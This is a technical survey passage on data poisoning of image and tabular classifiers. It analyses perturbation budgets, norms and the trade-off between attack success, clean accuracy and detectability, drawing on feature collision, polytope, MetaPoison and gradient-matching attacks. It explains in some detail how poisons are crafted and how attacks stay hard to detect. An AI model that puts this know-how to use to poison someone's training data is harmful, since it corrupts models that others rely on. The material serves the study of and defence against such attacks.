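# Perturbation Budgets in Feature-Space Data Poisoning: Attack Strength against Model Accuracy

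## What the perturbation budget limits

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Most research on it concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. The training data for a classifier is a set of examples, each labelled with its correct class. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. Whoever controls some of the examples therefore has some control over the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts both inserting new examples and modifying existing ones as data poisoning. It traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generates signatures for recognising computer worms. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker alters an input to the finished model and does not interfere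 with training.

An attacker who could rewrite the whole training set could teach the model almost anything, so any useful analysis limits the attacker's changes to a perturbation budget. A common claim is that a larger budget makes the attack stronger and the model less accurate on clean, unaltered data. Whether this is true depends a good deal on the definitions of features, budget and strong attack, all of which vary across the literature.

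A training procedure receives each example as a list of numbers called a feature vector. For a PDF file in a malware detector, the entries might record which kinds of object the file contains; for a small colour image, they are the brightness values of its pixels. Each inner layer of a trained neural network turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones, and the output of such a layer is the network's representation of the input. The final layer usually does something simple with the representation, such as drawing a flat boundary between classes, so two images with nearly equal representations tend to get the same label, however different they look.

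### Three meanings of "feature-space"

In the simplest sense of the term, a feature-space attack changes raw feature vectors, the rows of a table of measurements. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked a PDF malware detector this way in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* They inserted crafted feature vectors amounting to less than 5% of the training samples, which made LASSO, a standard method for selecting useful features, choose almost at random.

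Some feature vectors describe no possible object. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from phishing detection. The paper is about evasion, but poisoning has the same difficulty. One altered vector has the value 0.5 for a yes-or-no feature that records whether the page uses the mailto function. In the same vector, 100% of the page's links are empty and 20% are external. No real page can have these values. Such a change may be well within a small budget and still be useless to an attacker who has to submit an actual web page.

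Other attacks change representations directly. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied a common arrangement in which developers freeze a ready-made network and train only a final linear layer on its representations. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images, adding poisoned representations equal to 3% of the clean data reduced test accuracy from 89.71% to 53.10%. The poisoned representations were only slightly larger in magnitude than the clean ones. Lu and colleagues do not consider this a viable attack because injecting features "may not be realistic". An outsider can often supply images, but not the representations that the network computes from them.

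Split learning is an exception. Several organisations, the clients, each run the first layers of a network on their private data and send the resulting representations to a server, which trains the remaining layers. A dishonest client can alter the representations it sends. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists this attack as "embedding poisoning", and *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) proposes a defence in which the server discards representations that do not fit the rest of their class.

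The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in yet another way. The attacker changes inputs, typically images, to move their representations in a chosen direction. In feature collision, for example, poisoned images of one class acquire nearly the same representation as a chosen target image of another class. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two distances. One is the pixel distance between the poisoned image and its original, which must stay small for the image to look correctly labelled. The other is the distance between the poisoned image's representation and the target's. The budget generally limits the first. In a paper on a feature-space attack, a budget of ε may therefore mean that no pixel value changes by more than ε, with no stated limit on how far the representation moves.

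Results do not carry over easily from representations to images. Lu and colleagues searched for images whose representations would match the poisoned ones. At the same 3%, the best set of images lowered the model's accuracy by 14.37 percentage points, compared with 36.61 for the representations themselves.

### The budget as a set of training sets

The cleanest formal definition comes from work on certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated budget can change some property of the model. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, describe the attacker by the collection of training sets that the attacker could produce. Let D be the clean training set, with N examples, and let xᵢ be the feature vector of example i. Write η for the poisoning fraction, the largest share of examples the attacker may touch,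 and ε for the perturbation size, the largest change to any one of them. If only features may change, the budget is the set

T(η, ε) = { every D′ that differs from D in at most ηN examples, with ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε for each of those }

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of changes. The attacker picks one D′ from this set and the victim trains on it. Training yields parameters θ, and the attacker's score is J(θ), where J is whatever the attacker wants to maximise. The budget is an upper limit on the size of the change, so the actual change may be smaller.

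The largest change to a pixel value (ε) and the fraction of training images altered (η) are hard to interpret separately, because attacks with the same ε can have very different η. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) reports attacks on CIFAR-10 that alter 50 images, so η = 0.1%. It calls that count the "poison budget" and sets ε separately. Lu and colleagues examine "unlearnable examples", where the attacker slightly alters every image in the training set, so η = 100%.

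Sosnin and colleagues put a separate limit on changes to labels. If that limit is zero, the attack is clean-label, meaning the attacker alters only the features. If ε is zero and labels may change, the attack is label flipping. In a looser version of the budget, the attacker may replace some examples with any others from a bounded region, however different they are.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, use something close to that looser version. Their attacker adds points to the training set, and each point must come from a permitted set. This set might contain only images with valid pixel values, or only points close enough to the centre of the data to pass a defender's filter. An added point has no original from which to measure a perturbation, so the size of the permitted set limits the attacker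 in place of ε.

Several papers write the poisoning fraction as ε but do not all divide by the same total, so comparing them takes some care. Lu and colleagues and Suya and colleagues divide the number of added examples by the number of clean ones, so their 3% is 2.9% of the mixed training set and their 100% is half of it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses backdoors, which are attacks that make a model err on any input with a chosen pattern, the trigger. It gives the poisoned share of one of two equal classes, so its figure is twice η.

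### Norms and units

Suppose an attacker changes three features of an example by 0.3, −0.4 and 0. The maximum norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest single change regardless of sign, here 0.4. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance, here √(0.3² + 0.4² + 0²) = 0.5. A budget of ε = 0.45 therefore allows this change under the maximum norm but not under the Euclidean norm.

The difference is minor with three features, but it grows with their number. If every one of d features moves by ε, the maximum norm of the change is ε, while the Euclidean norm is ε√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, or 16 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, lets every value shift by about 6% of the full scale, a Euclidean distance of roughly 3.5. An ℓ2 budget of 3.5 would permit the same small change to every value, but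 it would also let an attacker raise twelve values from zero to full brightness and leave the rest of the image unchanged.

The changes a budget allows depend on the features' units as much as on the choice of norm. If a table of loan applicants lists age in years and income in dollars, ε = 1 under the maximum norm lets an attacker change each applicant's age by up to one year and income by up to one dollar. If the bank records income in thousands of dollars instead, the same ε allows income to change by up to 1,000 dollars. A value of ε therefore doesn't specify how much an attacker can change the data unless the scaling of the features is also stated.

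One remedy is to divide each change by the scale of its feature. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the feature's range Rᵢ and measure the size of a change δ as the largest value of |δᵢ/Rᵢ|. At their default ε = 1/30, a value in an age column that spans 60 years can change by up to 2 years, and a value in an income column that spans 150,000 dollars can change by up to 5,000 dollars.

A distance budget works poorly for categorical features. Tables often encode a category as a row of zeros with a single one in it, and *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that this puts any two categories the same Euclidean distance apart, √2. For example, moving an applicant from the second of three categories to the first turns (0, 1, 0) into (1, 0, 0). An ε below √2 rules out every change of category, and a larger one allows a switch to any category.

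Another sensible yardstick, besides range, is the spread of the data within a class, which Seddik and Seddik use to measure a trigger. A shift of 1 along a direction in which the members of a class typically vary by 0.5 counts as 2. Along a direction in which they vary by 4, it counts as 0.25 and is hard to tell from the ordinary differences between examples. The theory of Suya and colleagues supports measuring against the data. They proved that, for linear classifiers, attacks on general accuracy can do little when the permitted region is small and the classes are tight and far apart, so the same region could be harmless for one dataset and dangerous for another.

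### What counts as a strong attack

The attacker's score J(θ) depends on the goal, and researchers usually distinguish three goals. A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify test examples the attacker chose in advance, such as one person's photograph or one malicious file. Its strength is the attack success rate, the share of the intended errors that the trained model makes. A single run against a single target either works or fails, so a percentage only makes sense over many targets or runs.

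A backdoor attack targets every input that carries the trigger. The trigger has to appear in both the poisoned training examples and the inputs to the trained model. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses the usual setup, in which each model is tested twice. The trigger was a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of an image, and the poisoning rates were 5%, 10% and 20%. The first test measured clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test examples that the model classifies correctly. The second measured how often the attack succeeded on test images with the square added. It excluded images already in the attacker's target class,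 since they would count as successes without any attack.

Even then, the success rate starts above zero, because a clean model already makes some of the mistakes the attacker wants. In the two-class model of Seddik and Seddik, let S be half the distance between the class averages, in units of spread, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. A classifier trained on clean data is right with probability Φ(S). If the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes, the same classifier misclassifies triggered inputs with probability Φ(−S). For S = 2, these probabilities are 97.7% and 2.3%.

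An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, aims to make the model worse overall, and its strength is the loss of accuracy on clean data. Suya and colleagues count such an attack as effective only if the error rate rises by more than the proportion of poison added, so 3% of poison must raise the error rate by more than 3 percentage points.

The aim of an indiscriminate attack is therefore to lower clean accuracy. For targeted and backdoor attacks, lower clean accuracy is a side effect, and generally an unwelcome one, since a model that performs badly may never be deployed. Attack success and clean accuracy also need not be linked in these attacks. If a targeted attack changes only the model's answer on its one target image in a test set of 10,000, its success rate is 100% and clean accuracy drops by 0.01 percentage points. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) plots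 clean accuracy and backdoor success against trigger strength as separate curves, which are not mirror images of each other. The claim that a bigger budget brings a stronger attack and a less accurate model is thus a single claim for indiscriminate attacks, but for targeted and backdoor attacks it combines two claims, either of which could be false on its own.

### Lost accuracy and detectability

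A large budget also carries the risk that somebody notices the poisoning. Detectability is how easily a person or a filter can tell poisoned examples from clean ones. A defender can assess it from the training data before training starts, whereas clean accuracy is a property of the trained model. Zhao and colleagues accordingly classify attacks by stealthiness and by goal separately.

Both the poisoned fraction η and the perturbation size ε affect how easily an attack is detected. NIST describes a trade-off between attack success and the detectability of malicious samples, because filters work better against backdoors when η is large. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* warns that changes as large as ε = 16/255 are easier to spot on inspection, for instance when an annotator labels the images. Seddik and Seddik similarly say that the poisoned fraction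 governs how well an attack evades statistical detection, while the strength of the trigger governs how visible it is.

Lu and colleagues tested an attack meant to lower a model's accuracy, with and without a limit on the poisoned images. Without a limit, adding 3% poisoned images lowered accuracy by 29.54 percentage points. However, these images were meaningless noise with values about 100 times larger than those of clean images, and a routine check of the data would remove them. When the images had to resemble real ones, the same method lowered accuracy by 2.50 points, which would not meet Suya and colleagues' standard for an effective attack.

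A backdoor can be visible to anyone who looks at the training images, such as a white square in the corner, yet the model may classify clean images about as well as before. A drop in accuracy can sometimes reveal an attack, but only after training and mainly when the attack is indiscriminate. NIST says that developers can usually detect indiscriminate attacks by monitoring standard performance measures. An error on one chosen image in 10,000 would not show up in those measures.

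## The trade-off claim and a simple model in which it holds

For targeted and backdoor attacks, the claim about budgets amounts to two premises and a conclusion:

1. A larger perturbation size ε makes the attack stronger.
2. A larger ε lowers the model's clean accuracy.
3. Therefore an attacker who wants to keep clean accuracy high does best with an intermediate ε.

Some experiments support both premises. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) trained a four-layer image classifier several times, varying the number of poisoned images and the size of the perturbation. As either increased, accuracy fell and the attack success rate rose, even with perturbations of magnitude 0.01. The paper cautions that the result holds only for the kind of perturbation it used.

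The two premises alone do not imply that an intermediate ε is best. If every increase in ε gave the attacker a gain that outweighed the loss of accuracy, the largest possible ε would be best, and if the loss always outweighed the gain, the attacker would do best not to change the data. An intermediate ε is best only if the gain levels off while the loss of accuracy keeps growing, or if the attacker has a fixed limit on how much accuracy they will give up.

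### A threshold between two classes

Suppose each example has a single feature x and belongs to one of two equally common classes. In both classes x is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.5, but the mean is +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class. The learner averages x over the training examples of each class and assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average, so its threshold is midway between the two averages. With plenty of clean data the threshold is at 0, and the classifier is wrong about any input more than two standard deviations from its class mean toward the other class, which happens 2.28% of the time.

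Now an attacker moves 10% of the positive training points by ε towards the negative class, without changing their labels. Positives are half of the data, so the poisoning fraction η is 5%. The average of the positive class falls by 0.1ε, so the threshold, which is midway between the class averages, falls by 0.05ε. The attacker's target is a negative test point at −0.15, which the clean model classifies correctly.

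| ε | Threshold | Error on positives | Error on negatives | Clean error | Model's label for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.28% | 2.28% | 2.28% | negative |
| 2 | −0.10 | 1.39% | 3.59% | 2.49% | negative |
| 3 | −0.15 | 1.07% | 4.46% | 2.76% | on the threshold |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.82% | 5.48% | 3.15% | positive |
| 10 | −0.50 | 0.13% | 15.87% | 8.00% | positive |

Below ε = 3, the attack reduces the model's accuracy somewhat without flipping the target. The target flips once ε passes 3, at a clean error of 2.76%, and increasing ε further only reduces accuracy more. An attacker who can accept a clean error of up to 3% could use any ε between 3 and about 3.6. The conclusion of the trade-off claim is therefore correct in this model, and the best budget is the smallest one that flips the target.

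The ε an attack needs and the clean error it causes depend on the target. A target at −0.15 is easy because it is closer to the positive class than about 96% of negatives are. A target at −0.5 would need an ε above 10, and clean error would exceed 8%.

These perturbations are also very large. At ε = 2 the average moved point lands in the middle of the negative class, and at ε = 4 it lands at −3, beyond almost every clean example. A shift of one standard deviation, ε = 0.5, raises clean error by only about 0.01 percentage points.

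### Why accuracy falls slowly at first

When the classes are the same size, the point midway between their averages is also the average of all N training features. If the attacker moves ηN of the features by ε in the same direction, the sum of all N changes by ηNε and the average by ηε. The threshold therefore moves by s = ηε. The attacker cannot move it further within the budget, because at most ηN features can change, each by at most ε.

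With the threshold at −s, clean error is

E(s) = ½Φ(−2 − 2s) + ½Φ(−2 + 2s)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the error on positives, which falls as s grows, and the second is the error on negatives, which rises. Suya and colleagues prove a general version of this formula, for any threshold and any two normally distributed classes. The slope of the error is

E′(s) = φ(2 − 2s) − φ(2 + 2s)

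where φ is the normal density. At s = 0 the two densities are equal and the slope is zero, so the loss begins with a squared term:

E(s) ≈ E(0) + 4φ(2)s² ≈ 2.28% + 21.6% × (ηε)²

Doubling ε from 2 to 4 about quadruples the loss, from 0.22 to 0.87 percentage points. The approximation is still reasonable at ε = 10, where it gives a loss of 5.4 points and the true figure is 5.7.

As the threshold moves left, the model starts to get some negatives wrong and some positives right. Near 0, negatives and positives are about equally common, so these changes nearly cancel. At ε = 2, the model gets an additional 1.32% of the negatives wrong and an additional 0.88% of the positives right. Further left, negatives increasingly outnumber positives, and at −0.2 they are already five times as dense.

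The backdoor model of Seddik and Seddik has a similar cancellation. To first order in the poisoning fraction, the errors on the two classes change by equal and opposite amounts, so overall clean accuracy stays the same.

An attacker can flip a borderline example with little loss of accuracy because the clean threshold minimizes error, and a small move away from a minimum raises error very little. But a test point near the threshold changes class as soon as the threshold passes it.

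### Exchanging size for number

The threshold depends on η and ε only through their product, so the attacker can halve the perturbation and double the number of poisoned points without changing the threshold. Moving 10% of the positives by 4, 20% by 2, or all of them by 0.4 lowers the class average to 0.6. The threshold is then −0.2, clean error is 3.15%, and the model misclassifies the target.

The three training sets would look quite different to someone inspecting them. The first has a small group of positives far beyond the negative class. In the third, every positive has moved by less than one standard deviation and no single point stands out, but the attacker has to control half the training data.

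Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, found the same exchange in a detector of network attacks. The detector raises an alarm for anything further than a distance r from the centre, which is a running average of recent traffic. It learns only from traffic that it accepts. An attacker who wants it to accept a malicious request sends a series of harmless ones, each at the edge of the accepted region in the direction of the malicious one. Kloft and Laskov proved that this placement is optimal. If the average covers a fixed number n of examples, i poisoned requests move the centre a distance of r × i/n, which is again proportional to size times number.

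They tested attacks of this kind on recorded web traffic, with 250 training requests and attacks from 20 classes. The centre moved in proportion to the number of poisoned requests, at about half the rate in the formula. They attributed the shortfall to the approximations needed to turn ideal feature vectors into real requests.

The attack proceeds much more slowly if the detector never discards old data, because each new request then counts for less than the one before. Moving the centre by two radii takes 2n poisoned requests with a fixed window, but at least 6.4n with unlimited memory. Continuing legitimate traffic also slows the attack by pulling the centre back. An attacker who supplies a fraction η of the traffic can then expect to move the centre by at most rη/(1 − η), or about 0.05r at η = 5%, however long the attack lasts.

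Backdoor attacks trade trigger strength against the number of poisoned examples at a different rate, because the trigger moves the test input as well as the training examples, so its strength counts more than once. In the linear version of Seddik and Seddik's model, success depends on the poisoning fraction times the square of the trigger strength, so an attacker who halves the strength needs four times as many poisoned examples. If the trained model also learns its own features, success depends on the fourth power of the strength, and the attacker needs sixteen times as many.

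### Allowed and used budgets

So far the attacker has moved every poisoned point by exactly ε, but the budget T(η, ε) only sets a maximum. The premise that a larger ε makes an attack stronger means different things depending on whether ε is the exact distance each point moves or the most it can move.

If ε is the size the attacker is allowed, the premise holds, apart from ties. Let V(η, ε) be the highest score J(θ) that any training set in T(η, ε) produces. Every training set within a small budget is also within a larger one, so an attacker with the larger budget can repeat any attack that fits the smaller one. V therefore cannot fall as ε grows, though it may stay the same. This is true for any learner and any attacker goal.

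Suya and colleagues measured how a larger allowance affects a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When pixel values in the poisoned images had to stay between 0 and 1, the best attack raised the error rate by 2.2 percentage points. With upper limits of 2 and 3, which no real image could reach, the increases were 3.1 and 4.4 points.

If ε is the perturbation size the attacker actually uses, a larger value can weaken the attack. In the threshold example, the average of the poisoned positive class reaches −1, the average of the negative class, at ε = 20 and moves to its left at larger ε. The learner then places the positive class on the wrong side. At ε = 25 the positive average is −1.5, so the target at −0.15 is nearer to the negative average and the model correctly labels it negative. The attack therefore fails at ε = 25 even though it succeeds at ε = 4. An attacker allowed a perturbation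 of up to 25 could still have used 4.

Even the damage to overall accuracy peaks. Clean error jumps to 75% just after the reversal and falls back to 58% at ε = 30. Similarly, in the least-squares model that Granziol and Flynn (2025) analyse in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, the weight on the trigger rises and then falls as the trigger gets stronger.

The number of poisoned points is a little different. Suya and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, an attacker who adds points to the training set can use the full allowance and still get the best possible result. The attacker can choose surplus points that match the mixture of data already there, which leaves the trained model unchanged. So if a published attack does less damage as the poisoning fraction rises, it is not the best attack available.

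*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses a "tampering budget" that limits how many training examples the attacker may replace with other correctly labelled ones, but not how different the replacements may be. The attacker often uses less than the full budget, and sometimes none of it. If some training set within the budget would make the model err as desired, the attacker switches to it, and otherwise changes nothing.

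Suppose a learner gets a test input wrong for 1% of random training sets of 10,000 examples. By the bound that Mahloujifar and colleagues proved, an attacker can raise that figure to 99% by replacing at most about 300 examples in each set. The proof shows only that suitable replacements exist, and the attacker has to know the whole training set to choose them.

Most experiments run one attack at several values of ε, so their curves show the effect of the budget that the attack used. A curve that turns downwards is compatible with the proof about V, because it means that the attack used the larger allowance poorly.

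### Unequal classes and other learners

The threshold example depends on several assumptions, and the most obvious is that nobody filters the training data. At ε = 4, a filter that discarded distant points would remove most of the moved points.

The result also depends on equal class sizes. Suppose 80% of the data is positive and the attacker again moves 10% of the positives by 2. The threshold moves to −0.1 as before, but clean error falls from 2.28% to 1.83% because the attack moves the threshold closer to the best one for these classes, which is about −0.17. If 80% of the data is negative instead, the same attack raises clean error by 0.88 percentage points, four times the loss with equal classes. With unequal classes, the error has a nonzero slope at the starting point, so the loss is roughly proportional to ε even when ε is small. Whether a small perturbation lowers accuracy then depends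 on which class the attacker poisons.

The most important assumption is that the learner uses averages, which give a distant point more influence than a near one. Suppose the learner instead put its threshold midway between the class medians. However far the attacker moved 10% of the positives, their class median would fall by at most 0.07 and the threshold by at most 0.035. That wouldn't flip the target at −0.15 at any ε; the attacker would have to move about 31% of the positives. Beyond a certain distance, moving points further has no effect on this learner, so the attacker can't use larger perturbations to make up for poisoning fewer points.

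Support vector machines, a common kind of linear classifier, fall in between. They minimise the hinge loss, which is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. Suya and colleagues analysed a one-feature version that can move its threshold and swap its two sides but can't rescale the feature. Every point with a positive loss then has an equally strong effect on the threshold, however far away it is. Under their formula, adding poisoned points equal in number to 5% of the clean data moves the threshold in the example by at most 0.063, at which the clean error is 2.36%.

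Distance matters in that version only if it is extreme. When the poisoned points can lie about 35 units from zero, swapping the two sides gives a lower training loss, and the classifier gets 97.7% of clean inputs wrong. In simulations that let the classifier rescale the feature, as ordinary support vector machines do, Suya and colleagues found that the error rate climbed steadily as the poison moved further out. Distant poison shrank the weight on the feature, which brought the scores of the two classes closer together, so a small shift of the boundary caused many more errors.

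## Targeted attacks: success levels off while clean accuracy barely moves

In the threshold example, the attacker could flip the target only by moving a boundary that every other input shared, which lowered clean accuracy. A neural network represents an image with hundreds of numbers instead of one, so it is easier to change the model's prediction for one image without affecting the others. Tests of targeted attacks on image classifiers mostly support this, since clean accuracy hardly changes. The success rate also levels off beyond a certain ε.

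### Surrounding the target

Feature collision, an attack from 2018, is aimed at developers who freeze a ready-made network and train only a new final layer. Write z(x) for the network's representation of an image x. The attacker has a target image t, say a frog, and a base image b, an ordinary training image from the class the frog should end up in, say ships. The poisoned image is the x that minimises

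‖z(x) − z(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term pulls the image's representation towards the frog's, the second keeps its pixels close to the ship's, and β sets the balance between them. The resulting image still looks like a ship, so it keeps its correct label. Training the final layer to classify this image as a ship tends to make it classify the frog as a ship too, because their representations are nearly the same.

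Two images that collide in one network may be far apart in another, so the attack tends to fail if the attacker doesn't have the victim's network. Convex Polytope, a successor, therefore uses several poisoned images and places their representations around the target's. It relies on the fact that a linear classifier's score at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its scores at those points. Let w·z + c be the classifier's "ship" score minus its "frog" score at the point z. If this is positive for all k poisons and the target's representation is a weighted average of theirs, it is positive for the target too.

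Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Bullseye Polytope* that in this method, once the target is just inside the region between the poisons, moving it further in does not improve the attacker's objective. The target therefore stays near the edge, and a small difference between networks can put it outside. Their attack weights all k poisons equally and minimises the distance between the target and the poisons' average, which puts the target near the middle. They also tried nine sets of unequal weights, and the attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were more even, especially against unfamiliar network designs.

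Both polytope attacks replace the penalty β with a fixed limit, ε, on how much any pixel value may differ from the base image. Each poison can reach only the representations of images within ε of its base. A larger ε adds to these representations and removes none, so the poisons' average can get at least as close to the target as before.

### The Bullseye test

Aghakhani and colleagues measured how much this helps, using CIFAR-10 and networks that are small by current standards. The victim froze a network trained on 48,000 images, then trained a final layer on 500 others, 50 from each class. The attacker altered five of the 50 ship images, or 1% of the 500 (η = 1%), to make the network classify one particular frog image as a ship. The test covered 50 frog images and eight victim networks. The attacker did not have the victims' parameters and designed the poisons on 18 substitute networks.

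| ε (share of brightness range) | Steps out of 255 | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 4.5% | 92.01% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 33.0% | 91.69% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 40.4% | 91.75% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 42.5% | 91.76% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 39.8% | 91.80% |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 43.3% | 91.82% |

Most of the gain in attack success comes as ε rises from 0.01 to 0.03. From 0.05 to 0.3, ε grows sixfold and success rises by less than 3 percentage points. The dip at 0.2 amounts to about 11 of 400 outcomes. A larger ε can't weaken the best possible attack, so the dip is probably due to chance or an imperfect search.

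Clean accuracy is lowest at ε = 0.03 and rises slightly after that. It varies by only 0.32 points in total, so these results give almost no support to the premise that a larger ε lowers accuracy. However, the design favours that result, because the frozen layers had already learned CIFAR-10 from clean images and the poison could affect only the final layer.

Aghakhani and colleagues give two reasons for the plateau. First, once ε exceeded about 0.05, raising it further no longer brought the poisons' average closer to the target. Second, a larger ε doesn't remove the victim's clean frog images, and when the attack failed, it was usually because some of these had representations very close to the target's. The final layer then had both correctly labelled frogs and poisons labelled as ships near the target, and it classified the target as a frog. Often the model even classified a few of the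 poisons as frogs.

At ε = 0.1, adding poisons raised success from 28.0% with three to 42.5% with five, 49.5% with seven and 57.8% with ten. The distance to the target generally did not shrink as poisons were added, so the gain came from their number. Clean accuracy fell from 91.92% to 91.60%. In the threshold example, only the product of η and ε mattered, so doubling either had the same effect. In these attacks, doubling the number of poisons from five to ten raised success by about 15 points, while doubling ε from 0.1 to 0.2 brought no useful gain.

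Not knowing the victim's network probably also limits the attacker's success. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested the Bullseye attack at ε = 8/255 with 25 poisons among 2,500 training images. The attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's frozen network, and 8.5% of the time on two other network designs. With the right network, then, a perturbation of 8/255 is enough for most targets, so the ceiling near 43% in the Bullseye test is specific to what the attacker knew there.

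A single training step illustrates how poisoning can change the model's answer for the target and almost no other image. Training the final layer on a poison labeled "ship" adds a small multiple a of the poison's representation to the layer's weights for ships. If the poison has collided with the target, the target's ship score rises by a‖z(t)‖². The ship score of another image x rises by a z(t)·z(x), which is small if the two representations point in very different directions. Only images with representations similar to the target's are at risk, and most of those are too far from the decision boundary to change class.

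### Training the whole network

If the victim trains every layer from scratch, representations keep changing during training, so a collision arranged in advance may not last. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by simulating a few steps of the victim's training and adjusting the poisons so that those steps move the model towards misclassifying the target. In a fine-tuned model, the target's representation had moved across the class boundary, and the poisons had not gathered around it.

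With η = 1% and a pixel limit of 8/255, this attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. Clean accuracy barely changed until η reached 10%. Huang and colleagues also trained 72 models at each poisoning level (0%, 0.5% and 5%) and could not distinguish the levels by their accuracy curves.

Their test of perturbation size used one target bird and poisoned dogs at η = 1%. Larger perturbation limits raised success, and even a limit of 2/255 combined with a tight limit on colour shifts produced what they call "notable poisoning". One target bird is too few to show where average success levels off.

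*Witches' Brew* (2020) uses gradient matching, which takes less computation. It selects perturbations so that training on the poisons pushes the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the target with the wrong label would. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended this method to a harder task, where the attacker has ten photographs of a car and wants the model to misclassify the same car from other angles. They found that ε affected success more than the number of poisons did, and that the attack did well only at about ε = 8/255 and above.

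This result and the Bullseye result agree on small perturbations, although they look like opposites. In the Bullseye test, too, success was very low at an ε of 2.6/255 and rose steeply by 7.7/255. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than the size of the perturbations only once ε was well past that point. The MetaPoison result at 2/255 suggests that the point depends on the attack and the target.

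Chen and colleagues tested two attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 16/255, twice the common limit, and η = 1%. The attack that did better on most of them succeeded 76–90% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by 0.09 to 0.30 percentage points. Every layer of these networks learned from the poisoned data, so the frozen layers in the Bullseye test can't be the only reason that accuracy holds up.

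### Hard targets

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to make models classify each of 100 aeroplane test images as each of the nine other CIFAR-10 classes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight training runs and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of them.

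Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would be harder to poison. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often the models classified each test image correctly throughout training. Attacks failed more often on images that the models classified correctly early and consistently. For aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 images that the models got right most consistently, compared with 94% on the 50 they got right least consistently.

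They then varied the poisoning fraction η for ten hard and ten easy targets. For the hard targets, success was 0.64 at η = 1%, 0.78 at 2%, 0.71 at 3% and 0.73 at 5%. Each figure comes from 80 attempts, so going from 1% to 5% added seven successes. The easy targets reached 0.70 at η = 0.1% and 0.98 at 0.25%. This experiment changed the number of poisons but not their perturbation size. It extends the Bullseye result, where adding poisons still helped when a larger ε did not, by showing that for hard targets adding poisons eventually stops helping too.

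Some of the contrast arises because the easy group includes images that clean models often get wrong anyway. To exclude these, Xu and colleagues ran a test with frozen layers using only targets that every clean model ended up classifying correctly. The Bullseye attack still succeeded on 50% of the hard targets and 95% of the easy ones. The pattern doesn't always hold. Attacks on hard dog targets succeeded 96% of the time at η = 1%, and on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, consistency did not reliably predict difficulty.

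A mixture of easy and hard targets would be enough to make average success level off, because the first increases in budget flip the easy targets and leave mostly hard ones. In the threshold example every target eventually flipped, with a growing loss of accuracy, but in these networks some targets do not flip.

### An experiment in which accuracy fell

The experiment that supported both premises of the previous section's trade-off claim comes from an appendix to Smutny (2025), a paper mainly about a detector for altered images. Smutny trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using 500 images per class, and averaged three training runs for each result. Accuracy fell unevenly on the poisoned digit and steadily on the others.

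The number of poisons may explain part of the difference from the other attacks. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy fall only at η = 10%, and in Smutny's data a single digit makes up 10% of the training set, so heavy poisoning of one digit comes close to that level. But the number of poisons can't be the whole explanation, because Smutny varied it separately from perturbation size and reports that larger perturbations also lowered accuracy.

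The type of perturbation is probably important too. The polytope attacks, MetaPoison and gradient matching all search for changes that affect one chosen target. Smutny added patterns of a fixed magnitude to images of one digit, without targeting a particular test image. There is little reason to expect such patterns to leave accuracy on the rest of the test set unchanged.

Smutny also doesn't define the attack success rate. If a success is any clean test digit that the model misclassifies in the intended way, every success also lowers accuracy, so the two curves have to move in opposite directions. The experiment shows that a larger perturbation can lower accuracy in a small model with little training data, but it is weak evidence about attacks on a single chosen image.

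### Why the usual limits are 8/255 and 16/255

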